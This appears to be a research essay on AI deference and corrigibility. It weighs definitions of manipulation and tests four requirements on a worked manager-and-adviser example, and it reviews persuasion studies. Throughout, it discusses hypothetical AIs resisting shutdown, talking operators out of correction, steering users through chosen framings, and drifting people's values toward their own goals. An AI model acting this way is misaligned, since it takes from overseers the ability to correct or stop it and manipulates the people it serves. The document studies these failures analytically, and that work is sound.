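# Can one notion of AI deference be non-vacuous, helpful, robust to capability and trainable?

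## What it means to defer to people one can influence

An AI system defers to a person when it lets that person's decision determine what it does, even when it would have chosen otherwise. AI safety researchers care about deference because nobody can yet specify an advanced system's goals without risk of error, and people need to be able to stop or change a system whose goals are wrong. Deference is more complicated for a system that talks to the people who give it orders than for one that only receives orders, because it can influence the decisions it then obeys.

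An AI whose operator is thinking about shutting it down could disable the shutdown button, or it could leave the button alone and talk the operator out of wanting to press it. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, counts both as failures of what people ordinarily expect from an AI that accepts correction. The second is harder to detect afterwards, because there is no disabled button to find and the record contains only the operator's decision and the AI's compliance with it.

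In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give a more everyday version, in which a chatbot's training rewards it for long conversations. When the user asks it to stop, it can open a new chat window and carry on. It can also steer the conversation so that the user never asks. Carey and Everitt argue that for the user to be in control, the chatbot must follow her instructions fully and must not inappropriately influence her decision to disengage. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "inappropriately". A notion of deference is a definition that sorts an AI's behaviour into deferential and not deferential, and a useful one has to at least partly define which influence is inappropriate.

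### Principals and corrigibility

A principal is a person or group an AI should defer to, and an AI often has several. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on autonomous language-model agents, lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user, and treats whose interests come first as partly a question of governance. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. The problem of influence would remain even with a single legitimate principal, so it is enough to consider one operator here.

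Corrigibility is the property of accepting, and not undermining, correction or shutdown by the principal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the definition from which later work starts. A corrigible system, on their account, does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
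3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The second item comes from an argument about incentives. If an agent maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, it can usually expect a higher score by keeping itself running and that function intact. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, it has an incentive to prevent the change, including by misleading them. Soares and colleagues considered adding a penalty for deception and manipulation to the utility function, but thought this generally unsatisfactory. The agent would still have an incentive to give the programmers false beliefs, so it would search for exotic ways to do so that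 fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They wanted a system that never has this incentive.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the task. It sets aside deception and the repair and preservation of safety measures, and focuses on requiring that, in specified circumstances, the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests. An earlier formulation by Thornley also banned agents from causing the shutdown button to be pressed. The 2026 paper drops that ban because an agent might do well to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. So some influence on the operator's decision is welcome even in this narrower problem. The remaining requirement is also problematic, because an AI that truthfully explains that a fault lies in another machine may be preventing a shutdown request.

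### Why persuasion is harder to rule out than sabotage

We can test for sabotage without knowing what the operator thinks, by pressing the button and seeing whether the machine stops. A test for improper persuasion would have to compare what the operator decided with what she would otherwise have decided, or ought to have decided, and often there is no fixed answer. She may never have asked herself how much risk of a data leak she would accept to finish a medical trial a month sooner. She forms her view as she thinks and talks about it, including with the AI. Accurate information can also change what she wants, not just how she pursues it. For example, she may intend to cancel the trial but come to want it finished once she learns how many patients depend on it. Byrnes makes both points, and suspects that there is no principled line between good and bad changes of this kind, or at least none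 that would help anyone build an AI.

The 2015 paper already contains a small formal illustration of the difficulty. Soares and colleagues needed a manipulative action for their model, so they compared a default action $a^*$ with an action $a^-$ such that

$$v_N(a^*) > v_N(a^-) \quad\text{and}\quad p(\text{press};\, a^*) > p(\text{press};\, a^-).$$

Here $v_N$ is the value that the programmers' first attempt at a utility function assigns to an action if nobody presses the button, and $p(\text{press};\, a)$ is the probability that they press it after action $a$. The agent gives up some of this value to make shutdown less likely. Deceiving the programmers can fit this pattern, but as the paper acknowledges, so can innocent behavior. For example, the agent might spend extra effort making sure that a new subagent is corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that they have nothing to worry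 about. The two inequalities are therefore not sufficient for manipulation. They are not necessary either, since many manipulative actions do not have this form.

An AI that says only true things can still manipulate the people it defers to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. The order in which facts are presented matters too. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Because the surgeon has to give one of the figures first, some defenders of such nudges infer that choosing the frame on purpose cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia replies that a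 passenger on a packed subway car is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't excuse using the crowding to shove a rival for a job out through the closing doors. An AI reporting to its operator is in the surgeon's position with every message. It cannot avoid influencing the operator, but it could still refrain from choosing its wording for that purpose.

Counsel is influence on a person's beliefs or goals that deference should allow, such as a clear explanation, and manipulation is influence that it should exclude. These definitions only label the two kinds of influence, and people may apply the labels according to taste. Byrnes suggests that people call an interaction counsel if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. A notion of deference needs a firmer way to distinguish them.

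### Competing definitions of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues classify definitions of manipulation by four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Philosophers have also studied a fifth at length, whether the influence bypasses a person's reason.

Incentives are the easiest of these to put in engineering terms. An AI has an incentive to influence someone if the influence would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives in a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the AI's decisions to features of the world and those features to the reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through the user's preferences, the AI has an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues find that such an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system that has the incentive may lack the data or training to learn to act on it, and an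 untrained system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance. The analysis also depends on the choice of nodes, and it is far from obvious how to represent a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI itself as separate nodes.

Requiring intent keeps accidental influence from counting as manipulation. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an AI intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would bring it about, and benefits from it. Checking foresight means examining the system's model of the world, which in a language model is implicit and hard to access. But without an intent requirement, a system that was only trying out actions and once happened on a covert, harmful message would count as a manipulator. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the more basic question of whether anyone can analyse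 a system's outputs as manipulation when no human user intended the influence.

Michael Klenk takes a middle position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replaces intent with negligence, so that a manipulator is someone who disregards whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the target. This looks promising for machines whose purposes nobody can establish, although it still has to be settled what "disregards" means for software. The choice of definition matters for corrigibility because the second criterion of 2015 bans *attempts* to manipulate. Carey and Everitt point out that formalising it directly would therefore probably need a theory of intent. They prefer a definition based on behaviour and its consequences, which an outsider can test without access to the AI's internals.

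The sources disagree most plainly about whether manipulation must be covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common expert view that manipulation means influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite, because influence you know about is persuasion if you assent to it and coercion if you do not. But the Stanford entry lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people call manipulative and which are hard not to notice. These counterexamples seem strong, at least if the definition is meant to match ordinary usage. With AI, it is also unclear how much a user must understand for influence not to count as covert. Hardly any user understands how a chatbot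 arrives at its replies, so on a loose reading almost everything it does is covert, and Carroll and colleagues see no context-independent answer to how much ignorance is too much.

A definition by harm depends on whether the person ends up worse off than if the AI had not acted. Applying it requires a comparison case and a judgement about which changes in a person count as harmful, which will be politically fraught for changes such as a shift in political opinion. Harm and manipulation also don't always occur together. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She benefits, yet it would seem better if the friend had found another way. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI that nudges someone to stand up, either because her vital signs suggest a health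 risk or mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules. Her body may benefit equally in both cases. If only the second nudge is manipulation, the difference is whose interest the nudge serves, which a measure of harm to her would not capture.

Bypassing reason comes closest to what many people have in mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation this way, as influence that works by deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, so its definition also requires intent. Philosophers have found "bypassing reason" hard to define precisely. A strict reading covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, but excludes charm, guilt and gaslighting, because none of these stops deliberation altogether. A loose reading covers any non-rational influence, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up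 for an interview. Widening "reason" to include appropriate emotion requires saying which emotional appeals are appropriate, which is more or less the original question. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) separates influence that operates beneath awareness from influence that triggers feelings a person notices but which contradict her considered judgement. It also describes the boundary between manipulation and rational persuasion as hard to maintain in practice, because many ordinary exchanges contain both.

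Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which leaves out nagging, or as pressure, which leaves out Iago's treatment of Othello. A definition that allows either covers both cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. Cohen considers it a cluster concept, whose cases resemble the paradigm to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, a notion of deference cannot take an exact boundary from ordinary language, but it could still classify the clear cases correctly.

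### Four requirements on a notion of deference

People who build or audit AIs cannot wait for this dispute to end. They need a notion of deference that meets four requirements.

A notion of deference is *non-vacuous* if it excludes clear cases of manipulation. Under a vacuous notion, an AI could talk its operators out of every shutdown and still pass the audit, as long as it stopped whenever someone pressed the button.

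*Helpfulness* means that the notion permits valuable counsel, including the effort needed to make that counsel understood. This rules out treating all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have roughly proposed, even though doing so would easily satisfy non-vacuity. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more is meant to change beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't. Marcia Baron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. The opposite vice is withholding potentially helpful counsel, or not trying to stop a drunk guest from driving home. Developers have commercial reasons to want helpfulness, and an operator has a safety reason, because she may need the AI's own account of what it is doing to judge whether to shut it down. Anthropic's constitution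 for its Claude models asks them both to be genuinely helpful and not to undermine appropriate human oversight.

*Capability-robustness* means that the notion's verdicts stay correct as the AI gets better at predicting people and gains more options. An auditor examines the current system, but developers hope to rely on corrigibility as they build its successors. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes corrigibility as a safety net for testing and improving AIs in potentially dangerous settings, which is only worth having if it holds in contexts and at capability levels that nobody has yet seen.

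*Trainability* means that some procedure, using data that people can collect, favours AIs that meet the notion over AIs that do not. Developers shape AIs largely through training, so a notion that no obtainable data can reward would not change the AI. The supplement is pessimistic about trainability because an AI trained for corrigibility might learn a brittle proxy, behaviour that looks good in training but would go badly wrong in a more powerful system. For example, the operator's AI might learn to leave the button alone but learn nothing about what it is allowed to say to her.

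## Turning the four requirements into tests

The four requirements are easier to apply to a case with numbers. The following example and its numbers were invented for this report.

A manager must decide whether to launch or halt a project. He reasonably believes that the project is sound with probability 0.6. Launching is worth +10 to him if the project is sound and −20 if it is flawed, and halting is worth 0. An adviser AI knows whether the project is sound. It always carries out the manager's decision, so it would always defer if deference only meant obeying the final order. But it also chooses what to tell him before he decides.

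If the AI is silent, the manager works out that launching is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2,$$

so he halts and gets 0. The AI could instead explain carefully what it knows. The manager understands the explanation with probability 0.9, and then launches if the project is sound and halts if it is flawed. If he doesn't understand, he halts as before. The explanation is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 5.4$.

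The AI could also give him a pitch that is the same whether the project is sound or flawed, so he learns nothing about the project from it. The AI keeps stressing how many of his peers have already launched something and how timid he will look if he waits, until he comes to value a bold launch for its own sake. Afterwards he values a flawed launch at +5 rather than −20, so he always launches. Always launching is worth −2 by the values he held before the pitch, but $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$ by the values he holds after it.

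The *earlier self* is the manager with the values he had before the AI influenced him, and the *later self* is the manager with the values he has afterward. In the table, the later self is the one the pitch produces.

| The AI's policy | What the manager does | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Halts | 0 | 0 |
| Careful explanation | Launches if the project is sound and he understands | 5.4 | 5.4 |
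| Pitch | Always launches | −2 | +8 |

The earlier self thinks the pitch is worse than silence, while the later self thinks it is better than the explanation, and neither has miscalculated. Making the pitch less likely to work doesn't remove the disagreement. If it works with probability $q$ and he otherwise halts, it is worth $-2q$ to the earlier self and $8q$ to the later self, which have opposite signs for any $q > 0$.

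*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this kind of disagreement formally. It represents a person's state of mind by a parameter $\theta$, which determines how the person scores the AI's actions and can itself be changed by those actions. Each policy $\pi$ then has a separate expected value $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for every $\theta$ the person could reach. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy maximises $EU_\theta$ for every reachable $\theta$. The manager's situation is ambiguous if silence, explanation and pitch are the AI's only options. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob originally wants never to see conspiracy content, but once converted he always wants to see it. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the first exposure scores −100 and each later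 one +100, so over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues also warn that retelling an example can reverse people's judgement of it, even if the mathematics stays the same. In the manager's case, suppose the adviser had instead shown him, with good evidence, that his team would learn enough from a failed launch to make it worth +5. The pitch's row in the table would have the same numbers, but many people would call this good advice. The numbers therefore can't establish that the pitch is manipulation. That is stipulated in the example, where the pitch works through social pressure and gives the manager no information about the project.

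Defining deference as serving the earlier self well would also be a mistake. An AI could give the pitch only when the project is sound and otherwise keep quiet. The manager would then launch every sound project and no flawed one, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ to both selves, more than the 5.4 from the explanation. But the AI would still have manipulated him, and he may carry his new taste for flawed launches into his next decision, which he may make without the AI.

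### The four tests

The test for non-vacuity is whether the notion excludes the pitch. It should do so even when the AI uses the pitch only for sound projects, because the method makes the pitch manipulative.

The *helpfulness* test is whether the notion permits the explanation, including the work of making it clear. Suppose the manager would understand an offhand memo only half the time, making it worth 3. The other 2.4 comes from the AI noticing what confused him and trying again. Byrnes argues that an AI of the kind he studies can't successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. Such an AI is optimising for what the listener believes, and his beliefs are entangled with what he wants. A notion that bans all such optimisation might permit the memo but would fail the test.

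The test for *capability-robustness* is whether correct verdicts on the pitch and the explanation stay correct as the AI improves. A more capable AI might raise the chance of understanding from 0.9 to 0.99, which would make the explanation worth 5.94. It would also find new ways to produce the pitch's effect, some of which need no false statements. The test covers only verdicts that are correct to begin with, because otherwise a notion that permits the pitch today would fail two tests for the same fault.

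The test for trainability is whether developers can collect data that reward the policy the notion calls for. They can collect transcripts, the manager's decisions, the results of projects and his answers to questions, but they can't observe what he would have decided after a conversation that never took place, or his values except through what he says and does.

A notion of deference can be trivial by permitting everything or by permitting nothing. The first kind automatically passes the helpfulness test and the second automatically passes the non-vacuity test, so neither test is much use alone. Both kinds appear in formal work. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change, and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious. Scoring everything by the person's final preferences gives the AI what they call "carte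 blanche" to influence that person. Their most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every self the person could become finds it at least as good as the AI doing nothing, and in the paper's example of a user named Bob, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

Carey and Everitt had to rule out the second kind of triviality to prove one of their theorems. They call an agent beneficial if the person's expected utility is at least 0, a neutral level. An agent that always shuts down can meet this definition without doing anything useful. The silent adviser also meets it, because it scores exactly 0. The theorem concerns agents that shut down whenever that would leave the person better off. It gives conditions under which such an agent must also keep the person able to ask for a needed shutdown, and obey when they do. One condition is that the agent does not shut down indiscriminately.

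### Four notions that each fail one test

None of the four requirements follows from the other three, because for each one the table gives a notion that fails its test but passes the other three. These examples don't settle whether any notion can pass all four tests.

| The AI defers if it ... | Excludes the pitch? | Permits the explanation? | Survives a more capable AI? | Trainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
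| does whatever the manager accepts afterwards | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| stays silent | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| avoids listed tricks and falsehoods | Yes, for now | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| influences him only in ways he would endorse after ideal reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

#### Whatever the manager accepts afterwards

This notion permits the pitch because the later self values it at +8. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person is by definition happy in hindsight to have been brainwashed, and concludes that the judgement should ideally come beforehand. The notion also permits the explanation, which leaves the manager with a sound launch or a halted project. It would still permit the explanation if the AI were more capable, so it would still get that one verdict right. Training is straightforward, because developers can ask the manager the next day whether he is content.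 They already train language models in a similar way, using people's ratings of finished replies, although such ratings can mislead.

Whether this notion is vacuous depends on how long afterwards someone asks. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. In the first of four studies, when the researchers told a model without its usual safeguards to argue for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A manager who went through a similar debriefing might reject the pitch. However, the debriefing has to come from someone who knows what the AI did, and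 the researchers knew because they had instructed the model. Also, the study measured belief, and a changed taste for risk may be harder to reverse.

The helpfulness entry is also open to some doubt. A manager who is fond of his project may resent an accurate explanation of its flaws, and the notion would then exclude that explanation. In the same study, participants found the model that argued for the conspiracy less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and rated its arguments as stronger. The "Yes" in the table is right for the manager in the example because he cares only about how projects turn out.

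#### Stay silent

A rule of silence excludes the pitch, but also the explanation and its 5.4. The rule forbids all messages alike, so a cleverer message is still forbidden, and developers need only a log of the AI's messages as training data. This assumes the AI can influence the manager only by talking to him. An adviser that also built the prototype could influence him through how finished the prototype looked.

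Silence can also be manipulative. Carey and Everitt list withholding information, along with threats and deception, among the main ways a powerful agent might manipulate someone to avoid shutdown. In the example, silence does no harm because the manager halts when he hears nothing. But if he thought the project sound with probability 0.7, he would expect launching to be worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = +1$ and would launch by default. An AI that knew of a flaw and said nothing would then be letting him launch a bad project. The entry can still stand, because an AI that must always be silent can't choose silence for its effect on him. The same silence might well be manipulation if the AI could choose when to speak.

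#### Avoid listed tricks and falsehoods

This is the most realistic of the four notions, since developers could start using it today. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, gives a suitable list of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The researchers had a language model detect the cues in conversations, and checked its performance against 5,401 annotations by crowd workers and further annotations by experts and team members. A developer could use such a model to lower an AI's reward whenever a cue appeared. Fact-checking can also be automated. Costello and colleagues used a language model with web access to rate the accuracy of 95,707 statements.

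Training would be harder if the list also included misleading statements that are literally true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), judges labelled the techniques that human and AI persuaders used. They agreed least about which statements were misleading (kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Training is therefore feasible mainly for the items that judges can recognise.

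The notion excludes the pitch as first described, because pressure to conform is on the list. It permits the explanation, and some evidence suggests that a ban on falsehoods weakens honest counsel only a little. In their third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments against conspiracy theories. It lowered belief by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 for the same model without the instruction, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ban on tricks could weaken honest counsel more, because a judge could mistake an accurate warning for an appeal to fear if the flaw in the project might injure someone.

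The notion fails once the AI can build the pitch from true statements that use none of the listed tricks. Language models already do something like this in writing. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. Each model wrote one summary with neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up, without being told how to pursue that goal. Over 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the goal made little difference to which facts the models included. The largest shift was about one fact in every eleven scenarios. However, favourable facts tended to come earlier, and the wording tended to favour the institution. For example, a summary can put "just" in front of a cost of 8,900 dollars and leave the figure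 correct. The benchmark doesn't measure what readers decide, so it doesn't show that this would be enough to persuade the manager.

The truth rule in the conspiracy experiments gives better evidence on that point. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 11.9 points without the rule and still rose by 4.6 points with it. The fact-checker rated 5.9% of the relevant claims as false even under the rule, so falsehoods may explain some of the remaining effect. Still, about nine in ten of the theories were false, and the model increased belief in them using mostly accurate claims.

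Removing manipulative cues may not make a model much less persuasive either. In the Google DeepMind experiments on public policy, the model used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Both versions influenced participants more than a set of information cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Some of this influence was probably legitimate, as participants may have heard good arguments. In the health experiments, however, the version with more cues changed more people's minds. Still, a list of cues can miss much of what makes an AI persuasive.

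In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, however, persuaders used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%). If future AIs behave the same way, a fact-checker will catch nearly all of them. But these persuaders could also use falsehoods, so they had little reason to restrict themselves to true statements, whereas an AI that loses reward for every falsehood does have a reason. The "No" in the table is therefore partly a forecast that truthful pitches, which already work in a weaker form, will become stronger as AIs become more capable.

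#### What he would endorse after ideal reflection

Here the standard is what the manager would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. It excludes the pitch, provided he would not come to value flawed launches on his own, and it permits the explanation, which brings him closer to what he would have worked out anyway. A more persuasive AI doesn't change the standard, which depends on the manager and not on what the AI can get him to accept. All three entries assume that ideal reflection has a definite result, an assumption Byrnes questions.

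The trainability entry is "No" because nobody can observe the manager after ideal reflection. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but doesn't know what reward function or training environment would give an AI this motivation. If developers asked the manager, or a panel, to guess what he would endorse, they would be rewarding the AI for matching the guess, and the AI could influence the manager's guess just as it influences his decision.

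Carey and Everitt's definition of control has a similar problem. It requires that the person ask for shutdown whenever shutdown would be better, and that shutting down never leave the person below the neutral level. Both conditions refer to the person's true utility function. If developers had that function, they could build an AI that maximised it, and would have much less need for one that follows instructions. Developers may still find a workable substitute for the reflected manager's judgement, so "No" means only that no known procedure trains for this notion.

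## Checking the arguments that the four requirements conflict

Proving that no notion of deference can meet all four requirements would take an argument that covers every possible notion. Researchers have offered two arguments that point toward this conclusion. According to the first, an AI that predicts people well enough can steer them to any outcome using methods no rule forbids. According to the second, an AI can't explain anything difficult without trying to change what people believe, and therefore what they want.

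### Whether foresight lets an AI decide for people

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet to an ageing billionaire who is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the inheritance by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. Bringing a representative selection seems better, and asking the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on and choosing photos accordingly seems better still. But suppose he claims to care only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It is unclear whether a corrigible valet should coax him, and even less clear whether he should if only a manipulative conversation would get the billionaire to admit it.

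Armstrong then changes the case so that the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes one good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards charities with low administrative costs, charities that help animals, or charities that move him emotionally, and all of these would fit the vague values he started with.

The argument behind these cases runs roughly as follows:

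1. A capable enough AI can foresee how a person will respond to anything it might tell them.
2. It can therefore lead the person to almost any conclusion by gentle methods that appear on no list of forbidden ones.
3. A notion that only forbids methods therefore doesn't constrain where the person ends up.
4. A notion that does constrain this must compare what the person comes to believe and value with some ideal version of it.
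5. Making that comparison requires most of a theory of the person's true values.

Armstrong concludes that strong, long-term corrigibility is part of the problem of learning human values, and that an AI that had solved that problem might as well pursue the values directly. He allows that an AI might only need to find a range of acceptable outcomes, and he thinks weaker forms of corrigibility could help people build safe AIs. If he is right, a notion of deference could be both non-vacuous and robust to capability, but someone would first have to work out what people value.

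A small calculation, invented for this report, shows how foresight could become control. Suppose an AI has $n$ true ways to frame a proposal, and the chance that the operator approves differs from one framing to the next. The $n$ approval rates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the AI picks a framing at random, the expected approval rate is 0.5. If it knows the rates and picks the highest, all $n$ of them lie below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so the expected approval rate is

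$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is 0.5 for one framing, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99. The AI would get $1/(n+1)$ if it picked the lowest rate instead, or 0.1 with nine framings. So it could make approval likely or unlikely without saying anything false. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives the same mechanism as a reason to expect AIs to out-persuade people. An AI can write many candidate messages and send the most persuasive one.

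The calculation assumes that framing has a very large effect. If the rates were spread between 0.4 and 0.6, the best of nine framings would give an expected rate of 0.58 and the best of 99 would give 0.598, and the AI could not get past 0.6 however much foresight it had. The calculation also assumes that the AI knows the rates. If it finds the best of nine framings only half the time and otherwise picks at random, the expected rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7. How much control foresight gives therefore depends on how far true messages can move people, which is an empirical question.

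### How far AIs can move people

Some of the best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader who could be a human or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The researchers compared their ratings with those of participants who had chatted about something non-political. The AIs were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information. The more skilled human groups had some preparation or practice, and their best performers could win up to £1,000.

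| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved participants | Further points by which the AIs beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then moved participants by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement and was still 4.1 points less than the AIs did.

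The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects are large, but they fall well short of an ability to lead anyone to any conclusion. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This decay is only partly reassuring for shutdown, because if an AI talks an operator out of pressing the button, the effect only has to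 last until the chance to press it has passed.

The AIs also don't seem to have won by foreseeing reactions. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AIs to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of these claims accounted statistically for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This suggests that the AIs' advantage came from the amount of information they gave, so the experiments provide little evidence about an AI that can pick the best of 99 framings.

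They do support the weaker claim that forbidding tricks still allows powerful influence, since few people would call stating many facts quickly a trick. Participants were also poor judges of what they were told, as their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate ($r = 0.05$).

### Foreseeing an outcome and aiming at it

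If a future AI could foresee every reaction after all, it would in one sense decide for people no matter what it did. If it knows that the chance of approval is 0.1 under one framing and 0.9 under another, it sets the odds whichever one it sends. But if it chooses between framings at random, or by a standard unrelated to approval, such as length, it isn't selecting for approval, and the expected approval rate over many proposals remains 0.5. Armstrong himself mentions techniques that might at best turn an AI's influence into a random walk instead of a push towards a goal.

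Armstrong argues as if a notion of deference could depend only on the AI's methods and the outcomes, which leaves out the AI's aim. Paul Christiano, whose work on corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, made this objection in the discussion beneath Armstrong's post. Christiano would ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answers that it wants him to believe some claim X, he can tell it not to influence him in ways he doesn't endorse, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it hides its aim, more questions will probably reveal inconsistencies unless it lies elaborately. He thought there were no borderline cases between cooperating and keeping up such elaborate lies.

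Armstrong answered that truthful replies can mislead. An AI valet could say, without lying, that its aim is to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies. Another commenter described a failure that doesn't require a bad aim. An honest AI with a slightly biased grasp of moral philosophy offers to lay out the arguments for and against valuing X. It makes them as clear as it can, and in doing so convinces the user of something wrong. The user could ask it any number of questions without finding a fault.

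The same commenter asked which user the AI should then defer to. Christiano answered that it should defer to the current user, so nothing pulls it back towards the user's earlier self. He accepted that the AI could change the user's values, but wanted it to do so in the way the user wants, leaving the user no worse off than ordinary reflection would. He treated the remaining drift as a separate and less urgent problem. The commenter was more worried, because small errors in the AI's idea of how users want to change could add up over many conversations.

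Christiano's reply defeats the argument as stated. If a notion of deference can sort AIs by their aims, we can use it to exclude the pitch without first settling what the manager ought to value. The remaining difficulty is finding out what an AI's aims are and training it to have the right ones. A notion based on aims would also have to accept the biased but honest adviser.

### Whether the concept of manipulation survives accurate prediction

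Byrnes doubts that a capable AI would go on thinking in terms of manipulation at all. His argument has these steps:

1. People ordinarily say that someone manipulated Ahmed if they trace his action back to that other person's free will and not to his own.
2. They also picture free will as something with no causes behind it.
3. The better an observer can predict Ahmed, the more causes the observer sees behind his choices, and the less room remains for free will of this kind.
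4. A capable AI will end up with concepts that track the world closely, and its motivations will attach to those concepts.
5. A trained aversion to "manipulation" will therefore stop constraining the AI as it gets better at modelling people.

In Byrnes's example, Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, Ahmed presses it, and people say that the button was pressed because of what Bob wanted. An AI with a good enough model of Ahmed would see Bob's lie as one cause among many, along with Ahmed's biology and surroundings. Byrnes compares the AI's view of people to our view of a pile of rocks we are balancing, where nobody asks whether they are letting the rocks be themselves. He also finds the human precedent discouraging, because people who learn to predict and shape what others want mostly use the skill freely and think of it as inspiration or charismatic leadership. An AI with a further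 goal of its own could likewise gradually shift people's norms towards that goal while classing each step as helpful advice.

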